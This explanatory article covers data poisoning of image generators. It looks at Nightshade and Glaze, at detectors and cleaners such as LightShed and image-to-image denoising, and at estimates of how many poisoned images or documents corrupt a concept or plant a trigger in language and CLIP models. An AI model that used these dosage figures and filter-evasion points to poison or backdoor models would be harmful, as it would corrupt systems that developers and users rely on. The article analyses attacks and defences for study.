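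Zeng and colleagues found that the choice of captioning model substantially affects how good the generator is, so replacing a popular public model with an obscure but weaker one could do more damage than the poison. A commercial service would cost $60,000 to $150,000 per 100 million pictures at the rates above. A private model could still be poisoned through its training data. *Shadowcast* (2024) describes how to do this with pictures and texts that appear to match to a human reader but steer the model towards the attacker's chosen concept. A captioning model corrupted in this way could pass its error on to every generator trained on its captions, even if nobody altered the generator's own pictures.

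As with Nightshade, developers have the advantage of time, because they can recaption old pictures with a newer model. Wu and colleagues have released their attack code and plan a version for artists called Hemlock, but they attacked LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM, and by 2026 open projects had moved on to Qwen3-VL. Pictures altered in 2025 would have to work against an encoder that the people who altered them never tested, and results for different captioning models range from under 1 per cent to 81 per cent.

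## Detecting and cleaning altered images before training

Developers already filter the images they scrape, so using those same filters to catch poisoned images would take the least extra work. Shan and colleagues tested such filters against the poisoning tool Nightshade in 2023, and the filters missed more than half of the poisoned images. In 2025, a detector trained on Nightshade's output caught almost all of them.

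### Filters that developers already had

One filter flags image-caption pairs with an unusually high training loss. A clean model has learned roughly what dogs look like, so it should make a large error on a pair that combines the word "dog" with the latent of a cat image. Another filter uses a model such as CLIP to find pairs whose image and caption don't match.

The loss filter and the mismatch filter each found 47 per cent of the poisoned images (their *recall*) and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the clean ones. The share of flagged images that were poisoned (*precision*) was 73 per cent for the loss filter and 63 per cent for the mismatch filter.

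The mismatch filter often misses poisoned images because CLIP still classifies a Nightshade picture of a dog as a dog. The loss filter wrongly flags clean images, because many web pictures with odd captions or contents also produce a high loss.

A filter with a recall of 47 per cent would remove 141 of 300 poisoned images and leave 159. In the tests on Stable Diffusion XL, the attack succeeded 85 per cent of the time with 100 poisoned images and 96 per cent with 200, so 159 are enough for it to usually succeed. Running both filters might not help much. If their errors were independent, 84 poisoned images would get past both, and the developer would lose 19 per cent of the clean data.

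The attack survived the filter partly because the team had used more poisoned images than it needed. The filter would hinder an attacker who had barely enough. It removes 47 per cent of the poisoned images but only 10 per cent of the clean ones, so the attacker would need about 1.7 times as many poisoned images to restore the original ratio of poisoned to clean.

The precision figures are also higher than they would be in practice. A filter with a recall of 47 per cent and a false-positive rate of 10 per cent can reach a precision of 63 to 73 per cent only if between a quarter and two fifths of the images tested are poisoned. In an update with 100,000 clean pairs and 300 poisoned ones, the same filter would flag 10,000 clean images and 141 poisoned ones, a precision of 1.4 per cent.

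A developer could probably tolerate discarding a tenth of the data, since MOSS-Image's developers discarded 2 billion of their 5 billion pictures for other reasons. But clean pictures with a high loss are likely to show unusual things, such as a rare instrument or a strange camera angle. The filter would then remove clean pictures of the concepts that have the fewest examples and are easiest to poison.

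Trainers can also count how many captions contain each word and look for unusual increases. A random sample of 100,000 image-caption pairs should contain about 100 captioned "dog", give or take 10, so another 100 would stand out. But real scrapes vary much more than random samples. For example, a new film can sharply increase the number of mermaid pictures online within a week. Counting also can't detect altered work that artists would have posted anyway, because it doesn't change the number of pictures for any word.

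A developer could also look for outliers among the gradients, since poisoned pairs for one concept all push the model's weights in a similar direction. This requires calculating a separate gradient for every pair, which takes about as much computing as one pass of training. Rare but unaltered pictures can also have unusual gradients.

### A detector trained on the tools' own output

Unlike those filters, *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that anyone can download Nightshade. The researchers ran the public tools on clean pictures to get pairs of the same image with and without the alteration, then trained a network to recognise the difference.

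The network is an autoencoder, like the encoder and decoder of a latent diffusion model. Instead of reproducing the picture, it learns to suppress the content and output only the perturbation, as *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* explains. For a clean picture the output should be nearly blank. The program measures how far it is from blank by its entropy:

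H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of output pixels with value i. H is 0 if every pixel is zero and 2 if the pixels are split evenly among four values. The program flags a picture when H exceeds a threshold, then subtracts the estimated perturbation to clean it.

LightShed detected 99.98 per cent of Nightshade images and correctly passed all the clean ones. Foerster's university, Cambridge, gives 99.98 per cent as the detector's accuracy, but it is the recall, so the detector missed 2 in every 10,000 Nightshade images. Foerster and colleagues also report that LightShed removed the alterations effectively and worked on images from several other tools, including Glaze, and that a single model could recognise images from different tools.

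A tool that alters pictures in an entirely new way would be a harder test. But artists could use it only if its makers released it, and a developer could then use it to produce as many training examples as needed. The LightShed team shares its code only for research, but this is a small obstacle, because a company with engineers could build its own version from the published method and the public tools.

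Good detection doesn't guarantee good cleaning. A developer who wants to keep the altered pictures needs a model trained on the cleaned versions to learn the right thing, and the evidence on this is less favourable than the evidence on detection. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), who include one of LightShed's creators, tested LightShed's cleaning against Mist in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*. They altered 100 pictures of cats from LAION-Aesthetic with Mist, cleaned them with the version of LightShed made for that tool, and used textual inversion to learn a new word from every five pictures. People compared the resulting images with ones from a model trained on unaltered cats, and preferred the latter in more than 85 per cent of the pairs. Pleimling and colleagues concluded that LightShed had failed to remove Mist.

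That conclusion may be too strong. The same people showed no significant preference for the unaltered cats over images from a model trained on uncleaned Mist pictures, so LightShed may have damaged the pictures more than Mist did. But the test used only about 20 pairs for each method, and the result concerns Mist, not Nightshade.

### One altered picture in a thousand

Suppose a set of a billion images contains a million altered ones, or 0.1 per cent, slightly more than the earlier rough guess of 0.07 per cent for MOSS-Image. A detector with LightShed's recall would find 999,800 of them and miss 200. The number of clean images it would also flag depends on its false-positive rate.

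| False-positive rate | Clean images flagged | Share of flagged images that are altered |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.01% | 99,900 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 999,000 | 50% |
| 1% | 9.99 million | 9% |
| 10%, with a recall of 47% (the older filters) | 99.9 million | 0.5% |

LightShed's measured false-positive rate was zero, but a test can't establish that the true rate is zero. As a rule of thumb, a detector that makes no mistakes on n clean images could still have an error rate as high as 3/n, which is 0.1 per cent for 3,000 images. The rate could be higher on web images, which are more varied than those in a test set.

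If 0.1 per cent of a billion images were altered, half of the images the detector flagged would be false positives. The detector could not be used to count altered images, because it would report a million even in a set that had none. The false positives hardly matter to a developer who only wants to remove altered images, since dropping every flagged image would remove 2 million, or 0.2 per cent of the data. The 200 altered images that the detector missed would be spread over thousands of concepts and could not noticeably damage the model.

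The danger for the developer is false positives that all come from one kind of picture. For example, if the detector mistook the paper grain in scanned watercolours for a perturbation, the developer could discard so many watercolours that the finished model would be unable to generate them, even if the overall false positive rate were tiny.

### Why the alterations have a pattern

Detection this accurate requires the perturbations to have structure that random noise lacks. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations* (December 2025) examined the changes made by Glaze and Nightshade with several methods, including analysis of their frequencies and of how a detector's internal features respond to them. Every method found that the changes had a regular structure and followed the content of the picture. In the frequency analysis, the changes added energy along the directions that already dominated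 the image instead of spreading it evenly.

This makes sense given how the tools work. They have to push the encoder's output towards a particular target with changes that people won't notice, and changes are harder to notice when they follow the lines and textures already in the picture. A trained network can learn the same features that hide the perturbation from people. In Fast Company Middle East's *Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?*, Foerster said that the tools always use the same method, although the perturbation varies from one picture to the next.

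Some artists run both Glaze and Nightshade on the same picture, hoping for double protection. According to the 2025 study, using one after the other makes the pattern easier to detect. More random perturbations would be harder to learn, but they might make the picture unrecognisable to people, according to Fast Company Middle East. Foerster said the team had thought about how to build much stronger perturbations, but could not guarantee that nobody would find another way to break them.

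### Asking an image editor to remove the noise

Cleaning may not even require a specially trained detector. Pleimling and colleagues gave altered pictures to ordinary *image-to-image* models, which redraw a picture according to an instruction, with the prompt "denoise the image". They used four open models, including FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, and also tried OpenAI's GPT-4o on fewer pictures because of its price.

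The method weakened all six protections it was tested on, although some of these were watermarks and none was Nightshade or Glaze. The closest to an attack on training was SIREN, which adds a hidden signal to a picture. A model fine-tuned on the picture reproduces the signal, so the owner can prove that someone used it. The owner could trace every generated image before cleaning, but only 1.6 per cent after FLUX had cleaned the training pictures.

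Cleaning also removed much of Mist's effect. In a test with 19 Van Gogh paintings, CLIP ranked Van Gogh among the three most likely styles for only 1.3 per cent of the images from a model trained on Mist-altered paintings. The figure rose to 48 per cent when the paintings were first cleaned with an earlier specialised method, and to 75 per cent when they were cleaned with FLUX. FLUX lowered the detection rate of VINE, a watermark hidden in the coarse features of a picture, only to 88 per cent. But VINE had concentrated its changes near the edges, and cropping away 0.7 per cent of the picture reduced the rate to 7 per cent.

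The newer models also damaged pictures less than DiffPure, the purifier that spoiled captions in the tests by Wu and colleagues. FLUX and DiffPure removed one watermark about equally well, but FLUX's output scored 0.78 for structural similarity and DiffPure's 0.31, where 1 means an identical picture. The researchers also tried to make protections that would survive cleaning by using the cleaning model while building them. One scheme's protection survived in only 17 per cent of pictures, and the other scheme failed completely.

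GPT-4o produced the best results in the cat study, where people often judged images from models trained on its cleaned pictures to be better cats than images from models trained on unaltered photos. But GPT-4o had in effect redrawn the cats, so using it to clean a base model's training set could add millions of AI-generated pictures. MOSS-Image's developers worked to remove such pictures from their data, and a developer with the same policy would more naturally drop the altered pictures than clean them.

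### The developer moves second

The experiments with cleaning all depend on the fact that an artist has to choose a perturbation before posting the picture, while the developer can choose how to treat it at any time afterwards. This gives the developer an advantage whichever tool the artist uses. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, analyzed this advantage for Fawkes, a tool that alters photos so that face-recognition systems learn the wrong face for a person. According to Scientific American, Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng built Fawkes before they turned to tools for artists.

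"Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition" describes a game in rounds. In each round, users post newly altered photos, and the company that trains the recogniser scrapes them and adds them to those it kept from earlier rounds. Suppose that in round 10 the company finds a training method that resists every alteration used up to round 9. It can then train on the photos from rounds 1 to 9 and ignore the newer ones, because a model that has learned someone's face at 20 can still recognise it at 30. A better alteration in round 11 is too late to help. Users stay protected only if their old photos fool every future training method.

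This is why Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reject the usual picture of an arms race. In their tests, the company didn't need to know about the tools. Fawkes, released in July 2020, no longer worked against a recogniser published in March 2021. LowKey, a rival tool released in January 2021, failed against a recogniser built on CLIP, which came out the same month.

A company that didn't want to wait could use the photo-altering tools to train its own recogniser. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues altered photos of half of the 530 celebrities in a public collection and trained a recogniser to treat the altered and unaltered versions alike. It then correctly identified the other celebrities in altered photos. The researchers could also detect altered photos almost perfectly, four years before LightShed did the same for art. They suggest that a tool might defeat this approach by giving each user a secret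 random element, but they consider how to design one an open problem. Such a tool would still be vulnerable to a company that waited.

Tools for protecting art have followed a similar pattern. *GLEAN* (September 2024) describes a remover trained on pictures altered by Glaze 2.1, the version released in response to Hönig and colleagues, and reports promising results. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) makes the same point about timing for tools that protect pictures from AI editing, and adds that artists must compute the perturbation for one model without knowing which model the other side will use. Developers may not need to clean the images at all, because the hardened image encoder that Lee and colleagues tested against Nightshade also handled pictures altered by Glaze, Mist and PhotoGuard (a tool against AI editing).

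*Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) proposes building part of the protection into the generator, which would respond to a faint trigger in a protected picture. The scheme still relies on changing the picture, and the paper lists resistance to cleaning as an open question.

### How much the delay is worth

The argument from timing applies very well to style imitation, because an old file is still just as useful for copying a style when a good remover appears. It applies less well to an attack on a base model, because the poison doesn't need to work forever. Nightshade came out in January 2024 and LightShed in August 2025. A model trained on poisoned pictures in those 19 months would already have suffered whatever damage the poison could do, and a remover published afterwards would help only with the next model. However, a company could have built its own detector as soon as it could download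 Nightshade.

Defenders of the tools reply that they were meant to make developers spend money on cleaning, but the cost looks small. If a detector were as slow as the captioning model that Chandrasegaran and colleagues used, checking a billion pictures would take 15,000 GPU-hours. At the $4 an hour implied by the figures for the first Stable Diffusion, that is $60,000, or 0.006 cents per picture, a price no artist could match when licensing work. Redrawing every picture would cost far more, but a developer with a good detector needs to redraw only the flagged ones, or none.

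Shan gives a better reply, which is that artists also benefit when a developer drops their pictures. On this view, an accurate detector turns Nightshade into an opt-out that developers have a selfish reason to respect. The opt-out works only while dropping a picture is easier or safer than cleaning it. When one picture in a thousand is altered, dropping it is clearly easier. If most professional illustrators altered their work, a developer would lose much of its best art by dropping the altered pictures, and would have a good reason to invest in cleaning them. So the protection would be weakest where artists had adopted it most widely. A developer can also store the flagged pictures and clean them for a later model.

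The makers of Glaze and Nightshade never promised permanent protection. MediaNama reported that when they released Nightshade, they warned it was unlikely to keep working because AI companies would find ways around it. That warning answers the charge that they misled people, but it doesn't help anyone who missed it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worried most about people who would never have posted their photos without a tool they trusted, and who ended up less private than before. An illustrator who posts a whole portfolio because Glaze or Nightshade seems to make it safe is taking the same risk.

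## What changes at the scale of a full pretraining run

Nobody appears to have published a test of poisoned images in the pretraining data of a current base model, so any estimate of how many it would take is an extrapolation. The only measurement to extrapolate from comes from a model that Shan and colleagues trained from scratch on 1 million image-text pairs, where Nightshade needed about 2 poisoned images for every 100 clean ones related to the target word.

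### Two per cent of 600 million pairs

The table applies that ratio to LAION-Aesthetic's 600 million pairs, using the semantic frequencies that Shan and colleagues measured. Each frequency is the number of pairs whose captions contain the word or a closely related one. The times are for one graphics card at 94 seconds per image. The last column assumes a set of 3 billion pairs, like MOSS-Image's, with the same mix of subjects as LAION-Aesthetic.

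| Concept | Related clean pairs | Poisoned images needed | Computing time | To post, if one in ten gets in | Needed in 3 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 72,000 | 1,440 | 1.6 days | 14,400 | 7,200 |
| Anime | 216,000 | 4,320 | 4.7 days | 43,200 | 21,600 |
| Dragon | 624,000 | 12,500 | 14 days | 125,000 | 62,400 |
| Sculpture | 5.9 million | 118,000 | 4 months | 1.2 million | 590,000 |
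| Portrait | 19.7 million | 394,000 | 14 months | 3.9 million | 2 million |

The one-in-ten survival rate for posted images is a guess, but *Mage-Flow* reports keeping about 1.3 billion of roughly 10 billion raw pairs, and a scraper will miss some pictures before any selection starts. Posting ten times as many images takes ten times the computing. On one graphics card, that comes to 16 days for "alien" and nearly 12 years for "portrait". A thousand people with one card each could finish the "portrait" images in about four days.

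The figures become less reliable further down the table. "Alien" has 72,000 clean pictures, which is within the range of 5,000 to 100,000 that Nightshade tested, and only the unrelated part of the training set is larger than in those tests. "Portrait" has almost 200 times as many related pictures as the largest test.

People have downloaded Nightshade more than 2 million times, so its users might produce enough altered pictures to attack "portrait", but they have no common target. If the 2 million altered pictures guessed at earlier, in a set of 3 billion, were spread over every subject, each concept would get a thirtieth of the required dose. If all 2 million targeted "alien", they would amount to almost 280 times the required dose, but the artists would also have to agree on what the model should draw instead.

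### Names with a few hundred pictures

Artists' names are often much rarer than nouns. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many pictures Stable Diffusion needs before it can imitate a face or an art style. They took four sets of 400 people or styles and counted the LAION images that showed each one. On average, only 60 per cent of the images whose captions mentioned a name showed that person or style. They then generated 1,000 images per name and sorted the names by frequency. The likeness improved sharply at between 200 and 600 training images, depending on the model and the kind of subject, far fewer than the 213,000 or so that Van Gogh had.

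The 2 per cent ratio gives about 4,300 poisoned images for Van Gogh and 12 for a painter with 600 pictures. Twelve is probably too few, because even 50 did not reliably corrupt a concept in the small from-scratch model. But a single illustrator could produce 100 or 200 altered pictures. The base model probably can't imitate an artist who has fewer than about 200 pictures in the training set, so there is little to corrupt in that case.

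What a model generates for an artist's name also depends on its training images for related concepts. Shan and colleagues poisoned 28 art styles, then asked for paintings by 195 artists known for those styles, without mentioning the style. With 200 poisoned images per style, the attack succeeded on 91 to 96 per cent of the generated images, depending on the model. Poisoning "cubism" can therefore corrupt the images a model generates for "Picasso". By the same logic, clean cubist pictures by other artists should help to protect "Picasso", so counting only an artist's own pictures probably underestimates the number of poisoned images needed.

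The concepts most vulnerable to poisoning are rare styles, uncommon nouns and the names of artists with a few hundred or a few thousand pictures in the training set. Corrupting a common concept such as "night" or "portrait" in a full pretraining run would take a large, coordinated campaign.

### Does the need really grow with the clean data?

If a fixed number of poisoned images were enough at every scale, a few hundred could break "portrait" too, and the table would greatly understate the risk. A large experiment on language models seems at first to support the fixed-number assumption.

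Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, larger models were trained on proportionally more text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments.

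The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's, so a twentyfold difference in the poison fraction hardly mattered. The team found the same pattern when it continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model with a trigger that switched its output from English to German. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether they made up 0.1 or 5 per cent of the data.

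But ordinary documents don't contain a rare trigger, so even billions of them give the model no evidence about what should follow it. "Portrait", by contrast, appears in about a million LAION-Aesthetic captions, and an attack on that word has to outweigh the clean image-caption pairs, which are most of them, that train the model on what a portrait looks like.

The team's fine-tuning tests, in which it trained a chatbot to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed, had a similar feature. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack, but the added examples were harmless requests. In every run, the clean examples closest to the attack, which were harmful requests with a correct refusal, equalled the poisoned ones in number.

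The language-model results and the Nightshade results therefore agree that unrelated data do little to dilute poison. A rough rule that fits both is

poisoned examples needed ≈ a fixed minimum + k × clean examples about the same thing

For Nightshade, k is about 0.02. For a trigger, the second term is zero, so only the minimum applies, which was between 100 and 250 documents in these tests. For "alien" in 600 million pairs, the second term is 1,440. The rule is an inference from two very different kinds of model, and nobody appears to have tested it.

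On this reading, attacks that use a secret trigger should be measured by the number of poisoned samples, and attacks on an ordinary word by the poisoned share of that concept's images. Souly and colleagues argue that attacks get easier as training sets grow, because an attacker has more places to plant the same few documents. That is reasonable for triggers, but for a word like "portrait", a bigger scrape also brings in more portraits, which dilute the poison. A secret trigger is also little use to artists, who want ordinary prompts to fail.

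Evidence from image-text models supports part of this. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) trained versions of CLIP to react to a small checkerboard patch on an image. With 300 poisoned images, the attack worked equally well in sets of 50,000 and 3 million pairs. With 75, it worked in sets of up to about a million pairs but weakened in larger ones, so dilution can weaken even a trigger when there are few poisoned examples. Larger models were easier to attack. One with a million parameters never learned the backdoor, while one with 30 million always did. If the same is true of generators, the 2 per cent ratio may overstate what an attack on a much larger model would need.

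Other attacks on CLIP also depend strongly on the number of poisoned samples. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) poisons the captions, and its success rose steeply once there were enough poisoned samples, then levelled off. On its noisier dataset, 35 samples per target image were enough to reach the plateau. But attacks don't all scale the same way. When *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) enlarged an image classifier's training set from 500 to 50,000 pictures while keeping the poison at 1 per cent, some attacks became stronger and others weaker.

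Clean data can even make a poison more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), poisoned examples had little or no effect on language models by themselves, but taught them a trait tied to a trigger when combined with clean data. The clean examples seem to show the model where the trait doesn't apply, which makes the trigger more specific. This doesn't apply to overwriting "dog", because the clean examples in that case contain the word whose meaning the attacker wants to change.

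No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how the number of poisoned images needed for an attack changes with the size of a diffusion model's pretraining set. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) notes that poisoning attacks on text-to-image models have mostly targeted fine-tuning. Cost is an obvious reason. Verma and colleagues estimated that finding their threshold directly, by training a separate model for each number of images, would cost about $10 million for a concept with 100,000 images.

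A smaller test would still help separate the effect of dataset size from the effect of competition from the dog pictures. One run could keep the number of dog pictures fixed as the dataset grew, and another could increase it in proportion. At the training speed of the Nightshade experiments, training on 30 million image-text pairs would take about 240 GPU-days.

### Damage to the whole model at low doses

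Making a base model worse at everything is a different problem, because the clean data that compete with the poison are the entire training set. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with a controlled share ε of corrupted text and compared each with a clean twin. The relative rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, roughly followed

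Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

The exponent a determines how quickly the damage shrinks at low doses. If training responds smoothly to poison, a should be 2, because the clean model is at a minimum of the error, where a small change of size ε raises the error by only about ε². But Halder and colleagues measured non-integer exponents that changed with model size and training time.

They suggest this happens because a model learns much of what it knows from rare examples. They show how this could work in a simplified regression problem, where q describes how common extreme examples are. Damage scales with the poison fraction raised to the power q/(q + 2) if the number of examples per parameter stays fixed, and 2 − 2/q if data are plentiful. With q = 3, these exponents are 0.6 and 1.33. Cutting the poison fraction a hundredfold would then reduce the damage about 16-fold in the first case and 460-fold in the second,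 compared with 10,000-fold under the smooth theory.

Nightshade reports the only comparable figures for a generator trained from scratch, from tests that poisoned many concepts. FID rose by 5.3 points with 1 per cent poison and by 12.1 with 2.4 per cent, which implies a power-law exponent of about 0.9. Extending that trend to 0.07 per cent, the rough guess for MOSS-Image, gives a rise of about half a point. The paper's two scores for its clean model, 17.2 and 17.5, differ by 0.3. This is a long extrapolation from two points, and FID is not perplexity, but it suggests that scattered altered pictures would do barely noticeable damage to a full-size model.

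### Filters and duplicate removal

The extrapolations so far treat the training set as a random sample of the web, but developers select their data heavily. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out that earlier work on language models had not examined whether poison survives scraping and quality filters. There are only scattered tests of this for images.

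Discarding pictures at random hardly protects a model, because it removes clean pictures at the same rate as poisoned ones. *Symbiotic-MoE* (2026) describes training on about 250 million pairs from a pool of more than 10 billion, so a given picture had at most about one chance in 40 of getting in. With LAION-Aesthetic's mix of subjects, that training set would contain 30,000 clean pictures related to "alien", and the attack would need 600 poisoned ones, or 2 for every 100 clean ones. Getting 600 in would mean posting 24,000, but the pool would also contain 40 times as many clean pictures, so the ratio would be the same. A filter protects a concept only if it removes poisoned pictures more often than clean ones.

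Quality filters may not remove poisoned images. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) describes keeping only images with more than about a million pixels, at least 0.15 bytes of file size per pixel, and high scores from two models that judge aesthetics and quality. *Lens* adds tests that discard blurry pictures and ones with little variation in brightness. Nightshade adds fine texture, which should help a picture pass those two tests. Aesthetic filters could remove poisoned art, since visible marks may lower its score, or increase its share of the set, since professional art probably scores better than the average web photo. These effects are inferred, because nobody seems to have tested current aesthetic filters on Nightshade, though Wu and colleagues found that quality filters missed their mislabelled pictures.

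Filtering can also make a model worse, which discourages developers from filtering more. In an early test, MOSS-Image's developers applied additional filters to 1.18 billion records and kept 43 per cent. According to the *MOSS-Image Technical Report*, the resulting model was worse on three of four overall measures and almost unchanged on the fourth. Its score for drawing text fell from 0.52 to 0.12.

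Filters for AI-generated pictures might remove some altered art by accident. The *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* describes running a detector and dropping every image from sources with a high proportion of AI content. Dropping an art-sharing site for this reason would also remove any altered art posted there. This is also an inference, and it depends on which sites developers drop.

The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) gives the reason for these filters. It says that a small fraction of AI-generated images in the training data can disrupt training and give the model's output a "plastic" or "greasy" texture, but it doesn't give a percentage. Generated images share the same flaws, so they may all push a model in the same direction, as coordinated poison does. This is probably the closest a developer has come to reporting that a small group of images harmed a large model, though nobody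 planted them.

Duplicate removal could hinder artists who post altered copies of their old work. Mage-Flow's developers compared images within each dataset, grouped those with a similarity above 0.9, and kept only the best image in each group. CLIP still classifies a Nightshade dog as a dog, so a similar model would probably group the altered copy with the original, and the filter might keep the clean one. New pictures would pass because they have no clean copy. Carlini and Terzis argue that deliberate attackers can always evade duplicate filters, which developers built to remove clutter rather than provide security.

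Removing duplicates can also make a famous name easier to attack. Many of the 213,000 Van Gogh pictures must be copies of the same paintings. If duplicate removal cut them to 20,000, a 2 per cent ratio would require 400 poisoned images instead of 4,300. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

### Resizing, older archives and synthetic pictures

Many developers begin pretraining with small images. LLaDA-Image's developers used random square crops shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels, and the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* lists two stages at about that size before the resolution rises in steps to 2,048. Nightshade's makers computed their perturbations on images of 512 by 512. Shrinking those to 256 by 256 merges every four pixels into one, which should blur fine changes more than the outline of a dog. In one of the fine-tuning tests, cropping and rescaling greatly weakened six poisons, which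 offers some support, but the effect on Nightshade in pretraining is only inferred. The later high-resolution stages would preserve more of the perturbation.

Older archives were compiled before altered art appeared. MOSS-Image's early experiments used ReLAION, a cleaned version of the 2022 LAION list, and Nightshade came out in 2024, so an altered picture could get in only if someone changed the file at a listed address. Archives of free images, such as the 12.4 million pictures in *Public Domain 12M* (2024), should also contain very little altered work, since people who object to AI training are unlikely to give up their copyright. However, nobody has checked these sets for altered pictures.

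An old list is, however, more exposed to people who buy expired domains, and Carlini and colleagues measured this. In 2022, expired domains accounted for 3.7 per cent of the images in VGG Face, a collection from 2015, compared with 0.29 per cent in the new LAION-2B-en. The figures for two even older face collections were 4.5 and 6.5 per cent. Both of these older collections came with hashes, but nearly all the download programs ignored them.

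Synthetic pictures could protect the concepts that are easiest to poison. Mage-Flow's developers found that web data had few examples of rare objects, unusual attributes and less common styles, so they added synthetic images and extra image-text pairs. If a developer adds 50,000 clean pictures of a rare style, an attacker would need another 1,000 poisoned ones at the 2 per cent ratio. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* reports that developers increasingly search for pictures of rare concepts and sample them more often. Finding more clean pictures should help, but sampling the existing ones more often also repeats the poisoned ones. These effects are inferred from the Nightshade results, since the developers added the pictures to improve quality and didn't test them against poison.

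### The last stage

Most current developers finish training on better and usually smaller datasets. *Wan-Image* describes looser filtering in pretraining, much stricter filtering in the later stages, and manual inspection of random samples. Inspectors are unlikely to find Nightshade images, which look almost normal. If 0.07 per cent of the images were altered, a sample of 1,000 would contain fewer than one on average.

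A clean last stage of training might undo earlier poison, and small tests offer some evidence. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the language-switching trigger slowly weakened. In the Nightshade tests, random clean images did not remove the poison, probably because few of them showed the poisoned concept. If a final set of 650,000 images, the size of SeFi-Image's, had the same mix of subjects as LAION-Aesthetic, only 78 images would relate to "alien". A clean last stage would therefore repair the rarest concepts least.

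A late training stage is also easier to attack when its dataset is small. A hundred altered pictures of aliens would make up 0.14 per cent of the related pictures in a set of 600 million, but 56 per cent in a set of 650,000. This is the best-measured effect, because most of the successful attacks on base models took place during small updates. Those experiments did not include a production pipeline's filters, though, and some late stages are large. The *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) mentions a billion images reserved for the stages after pretraining.

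An artist's altered pictures are also unlikely to reach such a stage. If 0.07 per cent of all pictures were altered, a random sample of 650,000 would contain about 455 altered pictures of all subjects, and the chance that even one of them showed an alien would be about one in twenty. Selection for beauty might raise the odds for professional art, but the attacker would still need around a hundred altered pictures of the same subject.

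Poisoning is more realistic when a company regularly updates a model on newly scraped images. Every Nightshade picture dates from 2024 or later, so a batch of recent images should contain a larger share of them than an archive that reaches back decades. Shan and colleagues name NovelAI, Scenario.gg and Lensa AI among the companies that keep training public models on new data for their own products. An update on a few hundred thousand recent illustrations would use a small batch made up of the kind of picture that Nightshade's users post.
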